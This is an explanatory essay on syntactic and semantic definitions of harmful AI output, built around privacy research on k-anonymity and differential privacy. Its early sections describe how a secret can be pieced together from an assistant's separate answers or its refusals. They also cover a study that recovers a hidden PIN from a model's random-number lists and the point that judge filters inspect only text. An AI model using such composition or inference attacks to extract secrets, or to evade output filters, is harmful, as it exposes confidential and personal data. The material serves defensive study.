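# Syntactic and semantic definitions of harmful AI output, and what privacy research teaches about them

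## What it means to define a safe output

Companies that run large language models, which are programs that write text in response to text, set limits on what that text may do. For example, a model should not reveal a patient's medical file, reprint a copyrighted novel or teach someone to build a weapon. To test whether a system keeps to such a limit, someone must first define what keeping to it means, and the definition can be of two kinds. A *syntactic definition* is one that an inspector can check by looking only at the output to see whether it contains the forbidden thing. A *semantic definition* limits what a person can learn or do because of the system's outputs, whatever those outputs look like.

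People who publish personal data faced this choice long before chatbots existed. Hospitals and statistical offices wanted to release useful tables without exposing the people in them, so they relied on rules about the table's form. One such rule, k-anonymity, requires every row to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Attackers still learned things about people from tables that obeyed the rules. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, instead limits what any observer can infer about one person from the published result. Many safety rules for language models still concern the text, so whether these models call for the same change of approach is a practical question.

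### A recipe in four steps

Suppose a company sells a hot sauce and wants to keep the recipe secret. It smokes the peppers over cherry wood, ferments them in brine for eleven days, blends in roasted pear and rests the sauce for a month in old cider barrels. The company gives its AI assistant the whole recipe so that it can answer customers' questions about allergens and storage.

A sauce company could forbid its assistant from producing any output that contains the recipe, or it could require that nobody who talks to the assistant can work the recipe out. These rules usually have the same effect, but they can differ when a customer asks several questions. Suppose a customer writes in four times over a month. When the customer asks about the smoky taste, the assistant says the peppers are first smoked over cherry wood. When the customer asks about fermented food, it says the smoked peppers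 then sit in brine for eleven days. It answers a question about fruit by saying that roasted pear is added after the brine, and a question about alcohol by saying that the finished sauce rests for a month in old cider barrels. Every answer is true and useful, and none contains the recipe, so the assistant has followed the first rule. It has still broken the second, because the customer can work out the recipe by combining the answers.

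An obvious repair is to forbid any output that contains even one step. The customer can then guess the wood. If the assistant says that it isn't oak or apple, but refuses to discuss production when asked about cherry, the customer can infer that it is cherry, even though the refusal contains no step of any recipe. The company can go on to forbid the denials too, and then the whole topic of wood, but each repair will close the route that somebody has just used. Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, similarly describes the successive rules for anonymous tables as "patches" on the most obvious flaws of the rules before them.

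A filter that checks all four answers together by reading the whole conversation would catch a customer who asks the four questions in one sitting. But it still checks only the text of that conversation, so it would miss the same questions asked from four accounts and could not account for a step the customer learned from a former cook.

### What an inspector would need to see

The two kinds of definition differ in whether an inspector can establish compliance from the output alone. To check the ban on printing the recipe, the inspector needs only a printout and the rule, which includes the recipe. To check that nobody can work the recipe out, the inspector would also have to know who is reading, what else they have read, and what the assistant would have written if the recipe had been different. The clearest case is the apology about cherry wood, which looks innocuous on paper and gives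 the wood away only because the assistant answered differently about oak.

This test has the same limits however capable the inspector is. Companies and researchers often use a judge model, a language model that decides whether a text breaks a rule, and a good one will detect a paraphrase or a broad hint. But *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) observes that the judges in privacy benchmarks for language models "inspect only the text". If the secret does not appear there in any wording, they report no leak.

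Security researchers have standard terms for what is missing from the printout. The *mechanism* is the whole procedure that turns inputs into a released output, including any randomness. For the sauce company, that means the model, its hidden instructions, any filter, and the randomness in the model's word choice. The *adversary* is a person or program whose goal, access and prior knowledge are stated. A guarantee against a rival who can send a hundred messages may give no protection against a rival who holds a copy of the model, so the two count as different adversaries.

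*Auxiliary information* is what the adversary knows from sources other than the output. Here it might be the list of ingredients on the bottle or a former cook's memory. Someone who already knows three steps needs only one answer. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, count auxiliary information among the most significant pitfalls in reasoning about privacy, because it can come from the web, public records or knowledge of the field. The *prior* and the *posterior* are the adversary's degrees of belief before and after seeing the outputs. A customer who thinks oak, apple and cherry are equally likely starts with a prior of one third for each. After two denials and an apology, the posterior for cherry is close to one. *Composition* is what happens to a guarantee when someone combines several outputs that are each acceptable alone.

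*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes an experiment that illustrates all of these. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues put a four-digit PIN into the hidden instructions of Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of random numbers. They threw away every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. Their adversary had a copy of the model and knew the wording of the instructions apart from the PIN, so it could try each candidate PIN and calculate how likely the model was to write those lists if that PIN were the real one. The prior was one in 10,000. In a trial on twelve PINs, the adversary never identified the exact PIN from one list or from three. With about twenty lists, it identified 24 of 50 new PINs exactly and had 36 of the 50 among its top five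 guesses.

Every one of those lists would have passed inspection. But the result depends on the adversary's access to the model. The method did much worse when the researchers scored the lists with a different model from the one that wrote them, so a rival who can only send messages to the sauce company's assistant could not use this attack as it stands.

The semantic requirement for the recipe also needs repair. A food chemist with a bottle of the sauce might detect the pear and the cider without the assistant's help. Taken literally, the requirement that nobody who talks to the assistant can work out the recipe would then fail even if the assistant revealed nothing. The company can reasonably ask that nobody gets further *because of* the assistant. Testing this requires a *counterfactual baseline*, a comparison case in which the recipe, or the assistant itself, was not available.

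Kasiviswanathan and Smith explain that any release of useful statistics will change some possible adversary's beliefs, because true facts about a population change what people believe about its members. They therefore compare what an adversary concludes from the release with a baseline, which is what the same adversary would have concluded if one person's data had been left out.

### Output or process, form or inference

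When the company replaces the ban on printing the recipe with the requirement that nobody can work it out, two things change. The company now judges the process that produces outputs instead of single outputs, and it asks what a reader can infer instead of what the text contains. Writers on privacy often treat these two changes as one. *Data Privacy* (De Capitani di Vimercati, Foresti and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes semantic definitions as those that constrain the mechanism, while Kasiviswanathan and Smith use the word for definitions that deal directly with an adversary's knowledge. Differential privacy fits both descriptions, so the difference seldom causes trouble in privacy research. The two changes are worth separating for language models because a company can make either one without the other.

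The case for judging the process rests on a thought experiment in Desfontaines's thesis. Someone who wants to know about a person called Camille writes an algorithm that stores three tables, all of which satisfy whatever rule for anonymous tables is in force. The algorithm publishes one table if Camille is in the data and has HIV, another if Camille is in the data without HIV, and the third if Camille is not in the data. Anyone who knows the algorithm can tell from the published table which case applies to Camille, even though the table satisfies the rule. Desfontaines admits that nobody would anonymise data like this, but real anonymisation programs adapt their choices to the data to keep the published table useful, and attackers have exploited that dependence to reconstruct original records.

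Language models can produce something similar by accident. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and told them to write a story that avoided every association with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set ten or eleven of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, including those it wrote while hiding "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. The hospital story reveals nothing on its own, but a reader who has several of the stories and knows the list of possible words can notice the missing lighthouse and guess the secret.

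However, judging the process is not enough by itself. Kasiviswanathan and Smith consider a rule under which changing one person's record may shift the probability of any result by at most a small amount, say one in a thousand for a data set of a thousand people. A mechanism that publishes the full record of one person picked at random satisfies this rule, because each person has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being picked, yet it exposes somebody every time it runs. An assistant that recited the recipe in one of every thousand conversations would meet a similar rule. Somebody therefore still has to work out what an adversary can conclude from a mechanism that meets the constraint. *A Framework for Extracting Semantic Guarantees from Privacy Definitions* (2012) likens privacy definitions to contracts that govern an algorithm's behaviour, notes that in most cases it is unclear what they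 guarantee, and derives the guarantees as limits on how much an attacker's beliefs can change.

A rule can be motivated by worries about inference and still be checked by inspecting outputs. ℓ-diversity, one of the successors to k-anonymity, requires every group of look-alike rows to contain several different values of the sensitive entry, so that a reader who finds a neighbour's group still cannot tell which illness the neighbour has. The rule is meant to limit what the reader can infer, but the data holder checks it by counting entries in the table. The same would be true of a judge model instructed to decide whether a shrewd reader could deduce a step of the sauce recipe from a given reply. The model would examine only that reply and would have to guess what a reader could infer from it.

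*Relating two standard notions of secrecy* (Cortier, Rusinowitch and Zălinescu, 2007) compares two properties of cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers communicate securely. A protocol has "syntactic" secrecy if an attacker never obtains the secret, and "strong" secrecy if an attacker cannot notice any difference when the secret changes. Both are properties of the whole protocol, and they differ only in that the first concerns form and the second concerns inference. The paper gives the example of an encrypted vote whose recipient acts differently depending on what the vote was. An attacker can learn the vote by watching the recipient, without decrypting anything.

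They also prove that under certain conditions syntactic secrecy, the simpler property, guarantees strong secrecy, so software that checks only syntactic secrecy is enough. One condition is that every encryption uses fresh randomness. Without it, the guarantee fails, because an attacker can encrypt each candidate secret and see which result matches the intercepted message. The adversary of Bhardwaj and colleagues does roughly the same with PINs, but compares likelihoods instead of looking for an exact match.

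A rule that is easy to check can therefore stand in for a semantic guarantee when someone has proved that the rule implies the guarantee. No one has proved this for the ban on printing the sauce recipe, and the four answers to the customer show that no such proof is possible.

Semantic definitions also have a drawback. The company can't show that the promise is kept by inspecting a single reply. It has to analyse the mechanism, or set adversaries on it and measure how well they do, and either way it must make assumptions about who the adversaries are. Clifton and Tassa's *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy* reviews the criticisms of both approaches in data publishing and concludes that both have their place. That seems right for the sauce company too. A filter that blocks the verbatim recipe is easy to build and stops the assistant from reciting it, but the company would be wrong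 to take a clean record from the filter as evidence that the recipe is still secret.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

The words "syntactic" and "semantic" have another use in writing on language models, which does not match the one above. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls a restriction semantic when it concerns the meaning of a text, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities, and syntactic when it concerns a pattern, such as a ban on any slur from a given list. *Position* (2024), by the same five authors, keeps this usage. In this sense, a filter that recognises the sauce recipe in any paraphrase is semantic, and one that searches for the words "cherry wood" is syntactic.

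Both filters are syntactic in the privacy sense, as the 2023 paper's formula shows. It defines a set P of permissible strings and a function that lets a string through if it belongs to P and otherwise replaces it with a permissible one, such as a refusal. Whether a string belongs to P may depend on its meaning, but the function still evaluates one string at a time. The formula does not include who reads the string or what they already know.

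Both senses of "semantic" are well established. Glukhov and colleagues use the word in its everyday sense, to do with meaning. The privacy sense comes from cryptography, where Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced "semantic security" in 1982 for encryption from which an attacker can feasibly extract only negligible information about the message. Glukhov and three of the four original co-authors later took up the idea behind the privacy sense, though without the label, in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes an adversary who wants to force a forbidden output from one who wants to infer forbidden knowledge.

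Other recent papers add to the confusion over these terms. *SoK: Semantic Privacy in Large Language Models* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic privacy" to mean protecting sensitive attributes that a text does not state but a reader can infer. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) contrasts "syntactic sanitization" with "inferential privacy", and reports that a language model can still infer demographic traits from the style of a conversation after names and explicit disclosures are removed. The term "inference-based", which Kasiviswanathan and Smith credit to Bassily and colleagues, would have avoided the confusion. From here on, "syntactic" and "semantic" have their privacy sense, so even a filter that could recognise every possible paraphrase of the sauce recipe counts as syntactic.

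## k-anonymity: a privacy rule about the form of published data

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, gave researchers a copy of the medical records of about 135,000 employees and their families, and sold another copy to industry. The commission had removed names and addresses and believed the data were anonymous, but each record still gave the patient's postcode, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge electoral roll, which listed the same three details next to each voter's name. Six voters shared the birth date of the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his postcode, so Sweeney could pick out his medical records. She sent them to his office, according to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental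 Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024).

Thousands of people share any given postcode, birth date or sex, but often only one person has a particular combination of all three. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, estimates from census data that 87% of Americans were probably unique on those three details. She uses the term *quasi-identifier* for a set of columns, such as these, that an outsider could match against another source. In 1998 she and Pierangela Samarati had proposed a rule to stop such matching. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k rows. Anyone who compares the table with an electoral roll then finds at least k rows that could belong to a given voter.

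### Making a table k-anonymous

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the records of eight patients. The quasi-identifier is postcode and age, and the diagnosis is the sensitive entry. Deleting the names gives little protection, because every patient has a different combination of postcode and age. The hospital therefore *generalises* the values, replacing exact entries with ranges until each combination occurs at least twice.

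| Patient | Postcode | Age | Published postcode | Published age | Published diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40211 | 23 | 40210–40219 | 20–29 | asthma |
| Ben | 40217 | 28 | 40210–40219 | 20–29 | flu |
| Cleo | 40233 | 34 | 40230–40239 | 30–39 | diabetes |
| Dev | 40236 | 39 | 40230–40239 | 30–39 | diabetes |
| Eva | 40251 | 52 | 40250–40259 | 50–59 | migraine |
| Finn | 40254 | 55 | 40250–40259 | 50–59 | asthma |
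| Gita | 40258 | 57 | 40250–40259 | 50–59 | flu |
| Hugo | 40259 | 59 | 40250–40259 | 50–59 | gout |

The hospital releases only the last three columns, with the rows in random order. The released table is 2-anonymous because its smallest groups have two rows. A larger k would put each patient in a larger group, but researchers would get less precise ages and places.

An inspector can check k-anonymity by counting rows, and Sweeney chose the rule partly for that reason. She wanted each published row to match at least k people in the outside world. To verify that directly, the hospital would have to collect the outside sources and compare them with its table, which she judged extremely difficult. She therefore required k matching rows inside the table, which guarantees k candidates outside it as long as the hospital has listed the right columns as quasi-identifiers. She assumed that data holders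 could identify these columns, but admitted that they could not always know what each recipient knew. She pointed to policies, laws and contracts for cases in which they chose the wrong columns.

### What a group can give away

Dev's neighbour sees an ambulance take him to the hospital. She knows his age and postcode, so she can narrow his row down to the two in the middle group. Both patients in that group have diabetes, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which row is his. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, call this a homogeneity attack and estimate how often chance alone would make it possible. They imagine 60,000 records with three equally common diagnoses that are unrelated to age or place. If the publisher sorts the records into groups of five, about one group in 81 will contain a single diagnosis, which exposes about 740 people in 148 groups. Real diagnoses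 vary with age and place, which would change the number.

Ben's group has two diagnoses, asthma and flu, so a colleague who knows that Ben doesn't have asthma can conclude that he has flu. Weaker knowledge also helps. Machanavajjhala and colleagues derive a formula for the attacker's belief in each diagnosis after seeing the table. The attacker multiplies the number of rows with that diagnosis by the ratio of the target's chance of having it to the chance for other people who fit the group's description, then divides the result by the sum of these products for all diagnoses in the group. If the colleague thinks that Ben is a tenth as likely as others of his age and area to have asthma, and just as likely to have flu, the colleague's belief that he has flu is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

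The attacker may even be able to add fake records to the data. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines's thesis, points out that one person can open many accounts on an online service. Someone who opens k − 1 fake accounts with the target's age and postcode can make the target's group large enough to publish, and then knows which row is the target's.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues first considered an ideal semantic definition, under which seeing the table should not change an attacker's beliefs much. They gave it up as impractical because a hospital seldom knows how illnesses are distributed in the population and cannot know what each attacker has heard from a patient's relatives. Their substitute, *ℓ-diversity*, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" sensitive values. In the simplest version, that means ℓ different values. A stricter and widely used version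 allows no value to fill more than 1/ℓ of a group's rows. An attacker who faces ℓ well-represented diagnoses then needs ℓ − 1 facts like "Ben does not have asthma" to be certain of Ben's diagnosis.

To make its table 2-diverse, the hospital can merge Cleo and Dev with the four patients in their fifties into one group of six, with postcodes 40230–40259 and ages 30–59. Diabetes then accounts for a third of the rows in the group, so Dev's neighbour can no longer be sure that Dev has it. But the table loses detail, because a researcher can no longer distinguish patients in their thirties from patients in their fifties.

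Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) showed in *t-Closeness* that counting distinct values was a poor measure of what an attacker learns. In one of their examples, a table holds 10,000 test results for a virus, and 1% are positive. A group with equal numbers of positives and negatives is as diverse as two values allow, yet anyone in it seems to have a 50% chance of infection instead of 1%. A group with 49 positives and one negative is exactly as diverse as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, although being in the first is far more damaging. Different values can also reveal similar information. If the three diagnoses in a group are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, a neighbour learns that the patient has a stomach disease.

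Li and colleagues propose their own rule, *t-closeness*. A table satisfies it if, in every group, the distribution of the sensitive value differs from its distribution in the whole table by at most a threshold t. To explain the rule, they imagine an observer who first sees the table with postcodes and ages removed, and learns how common each diagnosis is among all the patients. The observer then sees the full published table, finds the target's group, and learns how common each diagnosis is in that group. Li and colleagues accept the first gain in knowledge, because a hospital that publishes anything useful has to allow it. They limit the second because it concerns particular people.

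They measure the difference as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share further takes more work. They illustrate this with nine salaries, from 3,000 to 11,000 in steps of 1,000. For a group with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000, the shares have to move by 3,000 on average to match the whole table, compared with about 1,300 for a group with 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000. Both groups contain three different salaries, so they satisfy ℓ-diversity equally well, but only the first reveals that its members are badly paid.

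The t-closeness rule came closer to limiting what an attacker learns, but it had other weaknesses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small t weakens the link between the quasi-identifier and the diagnosis, and a medical researcher may need that link to study how illness varies with age or place. The rule also treats the overall distribution of diagnoses as public. If a clinic publishes records only of patients who share one disease, every group matches the whole table, but an attacker who knows that someone is in the table learns that they have the disease.

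### Two hospitals

All three rules concern one table at a time. Suppose Ben was also treated for the same illness at a second hospital, which publishes its own 2-diverse table. In that table, the group for his postcode and age contains one patient with flu and one with eczema. In the first hospital's table, his group contains one patient with asthma and one with flu. Anyone who knows that Ben went to both hospitals can work out that he has flu, because it is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups. Each hospital has followed its rule, and neither table reveals his diagnosis on its own.

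Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, called this an intersection attack and tested it on two sets of census records. The Adult set had 30,162 people and 14 possible occupations, and the other, from the IPUMS collection, had 70,187 people and 247 occupations. From each set they drew two random samples that had 5,000 people in common, and they anonymised each sample separately, with occupation as the sensitive value. They then gave an attacker the quasi-identifiers of the 5,000 shared people and, for each person, found the occupations that appeared in both of that person's groups.

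With k set to 5, the attack left a single possible occupation for about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. A short list would often be enough for an attacker, and the attack left no more than four occupations for over 60% of the shared people in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS. Raising k made the attack less successful because larger groups have more occupations in common. Tables that also satisfied ℓ-diversity or t-closeness were less vulnerable but still exposed many people, since two diverse lists of occupations can have just one in common.

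The extra resistance required much larger groups. In the IPUMS data, groups averaged 45 people when k was 10. Adding ℓ-diversity with ℓ at 5 raised the average to nearly 450, and adding t-closeness with t at 0.4 raised it to nearly 1,300.

These experiments assume the attacker knows which people are in both samples and can find each person's group. Some methods of grouping always make it possible to find the group. For one method that publishes averages instead of ranges, guessing the group by a simple rule of thumb was right about 70% of the time. The experiments' percentages also include anyone whose group had only one occupation before the attack, so they don't measure the effect of the second table alone. Even so, the attack needs no analysis beyond comparing two lists, and an acquaintance may well know which two hospitals someone has visited.

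Sweeney had warned about repeated releases in 2002. In her example, anyone could join two 2-anonymous versions of the same medical table on the column of medical problems, which made some patients unique again. She proposed deriving each later release from the first, or treating every column already published as part of the quasi-identifier. A single hospital can follow this advice for its own releases, but it can't coordinate with another hospital whose plans it doesn't know. Ganta and colleagues stress that the designers of these rules had not meant them for independent releases. They also prove that differential privacy and two relaxed versions of it keep a guarantee whatever else the attacker knows.

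*Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) examines records that Harvard and MIT published on 476,532 students in their online EdX courses. Experts in statistics and computer science prepared the data to satisfy American law on student records, with k set to 5. They made the table 5-anonymous for each course separately, using a quasi-identifier made up of gender, birth year, country, and enrolment and number of forum posts in that course. They also made it 5-anonymous for the list of courses each student took. They did not consider all these columns together, and Cohen found that 33,925 students were unique on the combined columns. Many students had left details blank, which makes a match less certain, but 9,125 remained unique under every way of filling in the blanks.

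Cohen then searched the professional network LinkedIn for 135 of the students and matched three of them to named people, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%. Each had enrolled in a course and failed to complete it, which their profiles did not mention. An ethics board told Cohen not to contact them, so nobody has confirmed the matches. The matches are evidence of a different weakness from composition. Cohen made them mainly from the course certificates that students displayed, which the experts had left out of every quasi-identifier even though EdX was working with LinkedIn at the time to let people post them. Sweeney had assumed that data holders can recognise which columns belong in a quasi-identifier, but here even experts did not. After Cohen reported the problem, the universities replaced the data with a heavily redacted version.

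### Why generalising as little as possible leaks information

The way a publisher makes a table can also reveal information. Suppose the hospital's software merges groups only when ℓ-diversity forces it to, so as to keep the table useful. The 2-diverse table has one group of six people aged 30 to 59. Dev's neighbour knows from the electoral roll that two of them, Cleo and Dev, are in their thirties and that the other four are in their fifties. Since the software didn't publish the two age groups separately, one of them must have broken the rule. The four older patients would break it only if three of them had the same diagnosis, and no diagnosis appears three times among the six. So Cleo and Dev must share a diagnosis. Only diabetes appears twice, so the neighbour learns that they both have it, which the merger was supposed to hide.

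This is a *minimality attack*, which Wong and colleagues discovered in 2007. The version here follows a worked example in *Transparent Anonymization* (Xiao, Tao and Koudas, 2010). The neighbour needs the published table, the electoral roll, knowledge of who was in the hospital, and one fact about the software.

Minimality attacks defeat ℓ-diversity by revealing sensitive values, but they don't break k-anonymity, because the neighbour still cannot tell which row is Dev's. Defenders of k-anonymity could therefore reply that a cautious publisher should treat every column as part of the quasi-identifier, including diagnosis. Every row would then match at least k − 1 others in every column. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness would add nothing, and none of the single-table attacks described so far would work. Cohen set out to show that k-anonymity can fail even with this precaution.

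The attack, which Cohen calls *downcoding*, reverses the generalisation. For example, a table might list four people with two yes-or-no columns, "old" and "rich". The publisher hides as few entries as possible while making every row identical to at least one other. In the published table, two people are old and have their "rich" entry hidden. If both had been rich, or neither, the publisher could have printed the entry and the two rows would still have matched, so one of them must be rich and the other not. An attacker can fill in the entries accordingly, which makes each of the two rows unique. The attacker needs only the published table and the knowledge that its publisher hid no more than necessary.

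Cohen proves two results about software that is minimal in this sense and generalises along a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent. For each result, Cohen constructs a data source and a hierarchy for which *every* such program fails.

In the first result, the data are numbers that fall into clusters of about k records. Most records lie near the centre of their cluster, but about one in k is a stray. In any given column, a stray record has an even chance of lying outside a narrow central band. For each entry, the software may publish the narrow band, the region around it, or a wide interval that covers both. When a cluster has exactly k records, the software has to make them all identical. It uses the wide interval only where necessary, in the columns where the stray record lies outside the band. An attacker can therefore work out the stray record from the pattern of wide and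 narrow entries and restore the narrow band for all the others.

This attack recovers hidden detail in a constant fraction of all records, however large the table, and in at least three-eighths of the columns of each affected record. Its probability of success approaches 1 as the table grows. The fraction may be small. For k up to 15, the proof shows that on average more than about one in thirty clusters are open to the attack. The second result is more severe, because the attack recovers detail in every column of every record. Cohen can construct data that makes this attack's failure rate arbitrarily small, but the data and the hierarchy are much less natural.

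The theorems show that k-anonymity offers no protection for some data, but they don't show how common such data are. Cohen accepts that the examples are specially built but argues that one counterexample is enough to show that the protection depends on an unstated assumption about the data. The attacker also has to know roughly how the data are distributed. Cohen had not tried the attack on anonymisation software, and knew of no freely available package that guarantees minimality.

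### A secret in the choice of table

A publisher might respond by generalising more than necessary. Xiao and colleagues invented a program to show that this can still reveal diagnoses. It publishes one particular 2-diverse table if the original records are exactly those of a certain eight patients, and a different table otherwise. A minimality attack fails on the first table because the program could have split one of its groups, so the table is not minimal. But anyone who knows the program and sees that table can work out all eight diagnoses.

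The algorithm about Camille in *Lowering the cost of anonymization* works the same way on a smaller scale. If at least two tables satisfy a rule, whatever it is, a program can answer one yes-or-no question about the original data by choosing which table to publish. With 1,024 acceptable tables, it can answer ten. The hospital in the example could start its age bands at 20 or at 25, and could widen the ages or the postcodes, so it has several acceptable tables even with only eight patients. A stricter rule reduces the number of acceptable tables, but it removes the problem only if a single table is left whatever the patients' diagnoses.

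Both programs are contrived, but minimality attacks work on ordinary software. The hospital's program merged Cleo and Dev with the older patients because Cleo and Dev shared a diagnosis, and this encoded that fact in the table, though no one intended it to. An inspector who has only the published table cannot rule out such a leak, however strict the rule is.

Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed *transparent ℓ-diversity*, which limits how confident an attacker can be about anyone's sensitive value, assuming the attacker knows the program, its settings and the quasi-identifier of every person in the data. They compare this to the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Unlike ordinary ℓ-diversity, their requirement can't be checked by counting diagnoses in a table, so they had to design three new programs and prove that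 each one meets it.

### The defence of k-anonymity

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, think researchers have dismissed k-anonymity too quickly. They value it because k has a plain meaning at any setting, which is that nobody should be able to match a person to a row with a probability above 1/k. They argue that downcoding works only against minimal generalisation, which they say publishers very rarely use because it is computationally hard to find. Practical programs settle for approximate solutions, often deleting difficult entries, or replace the values in a group with their average. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez believe an attacker cannot reverse any of these.

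Xiao and colleagues are right that Cohen's theorems cover only minimal and hierarchical methods. Their point about difficulty is weaker. Finding the table that generalises least overall is hard, but Cohen's attack needs only a table in which no entry could be made more precise without breaking the rule, which Cohen notes is computationally manageable. Xiao and colleagues also list several published algorithms with a similar property, that their groups cannot be split any further. It is therefore uncertain how many publishers use minimal methods. Avoiding these methods is sensible but not sufficient, because the program of Xiao and colleagues is far from minimal and still reveals everything.

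Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez accept that the traditional definition permits vulnerable methods, and recommend replacing it with *probabilistic k-anonymity*. Under the new definition, rows no longer have to look alike. Instead, an intruder who knows the published table, the mechanism that produced it and any outside file of named people must have at most a 1/k chance of correctly linking any named person to that person's row. One way to meet this requirement is to sort the records into groups of at least k people with similar quasi-identifiers, then shuffle the quasi-identifier values at random within each group. Every age and postcode in the hospital's data would then appear in the table as recorded, but next to a diagnosis that may belong to someone else in the group.

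This definition is no longer syntactic, because the guarantee depends on the mechanism and its randomness. A shuffled table may contain eight different combinations of age and postcode, and an inspector who sees only the table cannot tell whether the hospital shuffled the values or published them unchanged. The repair deals with downcoding directly, since a minimal method that let an intruder undo the generalisation and identify rows would violate the definition. It also removes an oddity of the old rule, under which deleting one row from a finished table can make it non-compliant although nobody has learned anything new.

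But the guarantee limits only the linking of people to rows. After a shuffle between Cleo and Dev, an intruder has a one-in-two chance of finding Dev's row, as the definition requires for k = 2, but still knows that he has diabetes. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez regard this kind of disclosure as arguably the most serious, and propose to prevent it by adding ℓ-diversity or t-closeness. Those are rules about the values in each group of the published table, so the protection of the diagnosis would again be syntactic. A program could satisfy both the original guarantee and the added rule while using its choice of groups to signal whether Dev had diabetes, as long as the signal did not help anyone find his row.

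The phrase "any outside file" is also too broad. Hugo is the only patient with gout, so an intruder whose file included diagnoses could find his row with or without a shuffle. For this method, the 1/k limit can hold only against intruders who don't already know the sensitive values, so the publisher again has to assume something about what outsiders know.

The definition also covers only outside files that name people, so it does not cover a second hospital's anonymised table. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez acknowledge that k-anonymity can fail quickly when two tables include some of the same people, and they advise against using it for repeated releases about the same subjects.

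## Differential privacy: a limit on what an adversary can learn

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Unlike k-anonymity, this goal concerns what readers know. It resembles semantic security for encryption, which Goldwasser and Micali defined in 1982. Cryptographers know how to build encryption that meets that definition, but Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal.

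### Why useful statistics can always expose someone

In Dwork's example, people consider their exact height private, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary has heard that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This remark reveals little on its own, but the adversary can combine it with the database to work out Gross's height, whether or not she is in the database.

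Dwork's proof shows that a remark of this kind exists for every useful release. For example, suppose the hospital with eight patients publishes only the number who had flu, and outsiders think an even number is as likely as an odd one. A former clerk who has seen the records tells Dev's neighbour that Dev has diabetes if the number is even and doesn't if it is odd. She learns nothing from this yet, because the clerk would have been just as likely to say it if Dev did not have diabetes. When the hospital reports two cases of flu, she learns that he has diabetes.

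The general proof uses the same method for longer secrets. Someone who knows the data writes a secret as a string of zeros and ones. They then derive a second string of the same length from facts that readers will learn from the release. This second string looks random to anyone who hasn't seen the release. Combining the two strings gives the remark, which also looks random, but a reader of the release can derive the second string again and use it to recover the secret. This works even if the published figures are noisy, as long as they are roughly right, because whoever writes the remark can build in error correction.

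*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) sets out the conditions more fully. In the simpler case, where readers learn the published facts exactly, those facts must contain somewhat more than three times as much unpredictable information as the secret. The secret must also be hard to guess from the release alone. Under these conditions, an adversary who has the remark almost always learns the secret with the release and almost never does without it. Dwork and Naor admit that such an adversary is arguably contrived. They conclude that no publisher can promise to prevent every disclosure, because "the obstacle is usefulness itself", but not that publishers should give up on privacy.

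Encryption avoids the problem because only the intended recipient has the key, so a message can be useful to the recipient and meaningless to an eavesdropper. A hospital that publishes statistics cannot use a key to separate the researcher from the adversary, because both read the same table and may be the same person.

### Comparing the world with and without one record

The remark about Terry Gross exposes her even if she isn't in the database. Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore replaced Dalenius's question with a narrower one: how much more likely does one person's record make any given result? If it makes hardly any difference, a disclosure can still happen, but the person's decision to take part did not cause it.

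Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, illustrates what this permits with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The finding harms her, but it would have done so whether or not she took part in the study. It may also help her, if it persuades her to stop smoking. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, accept that others know more about the smoker after the study than before, but don't count this as a leak of the smoker's information.

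That is a choice about what privacy should cover, and Mary might reasonably dislike it. But a rule that protected her from the finding would have to stop researchers from learning that smoking causes cancer. The comparison separates the harms she could have avoided by staying out of the study from those she could not.

### The definition

A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set T of possible outputs:

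Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

Pr is the probability taken over only the mechanism's own randomness. The definition assumes nothing about how likely each data set is. T can be any group of results, such as all those that would lead an insurer to refuse Mary. The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order, so one record can't raise or lower the probability of T by much.

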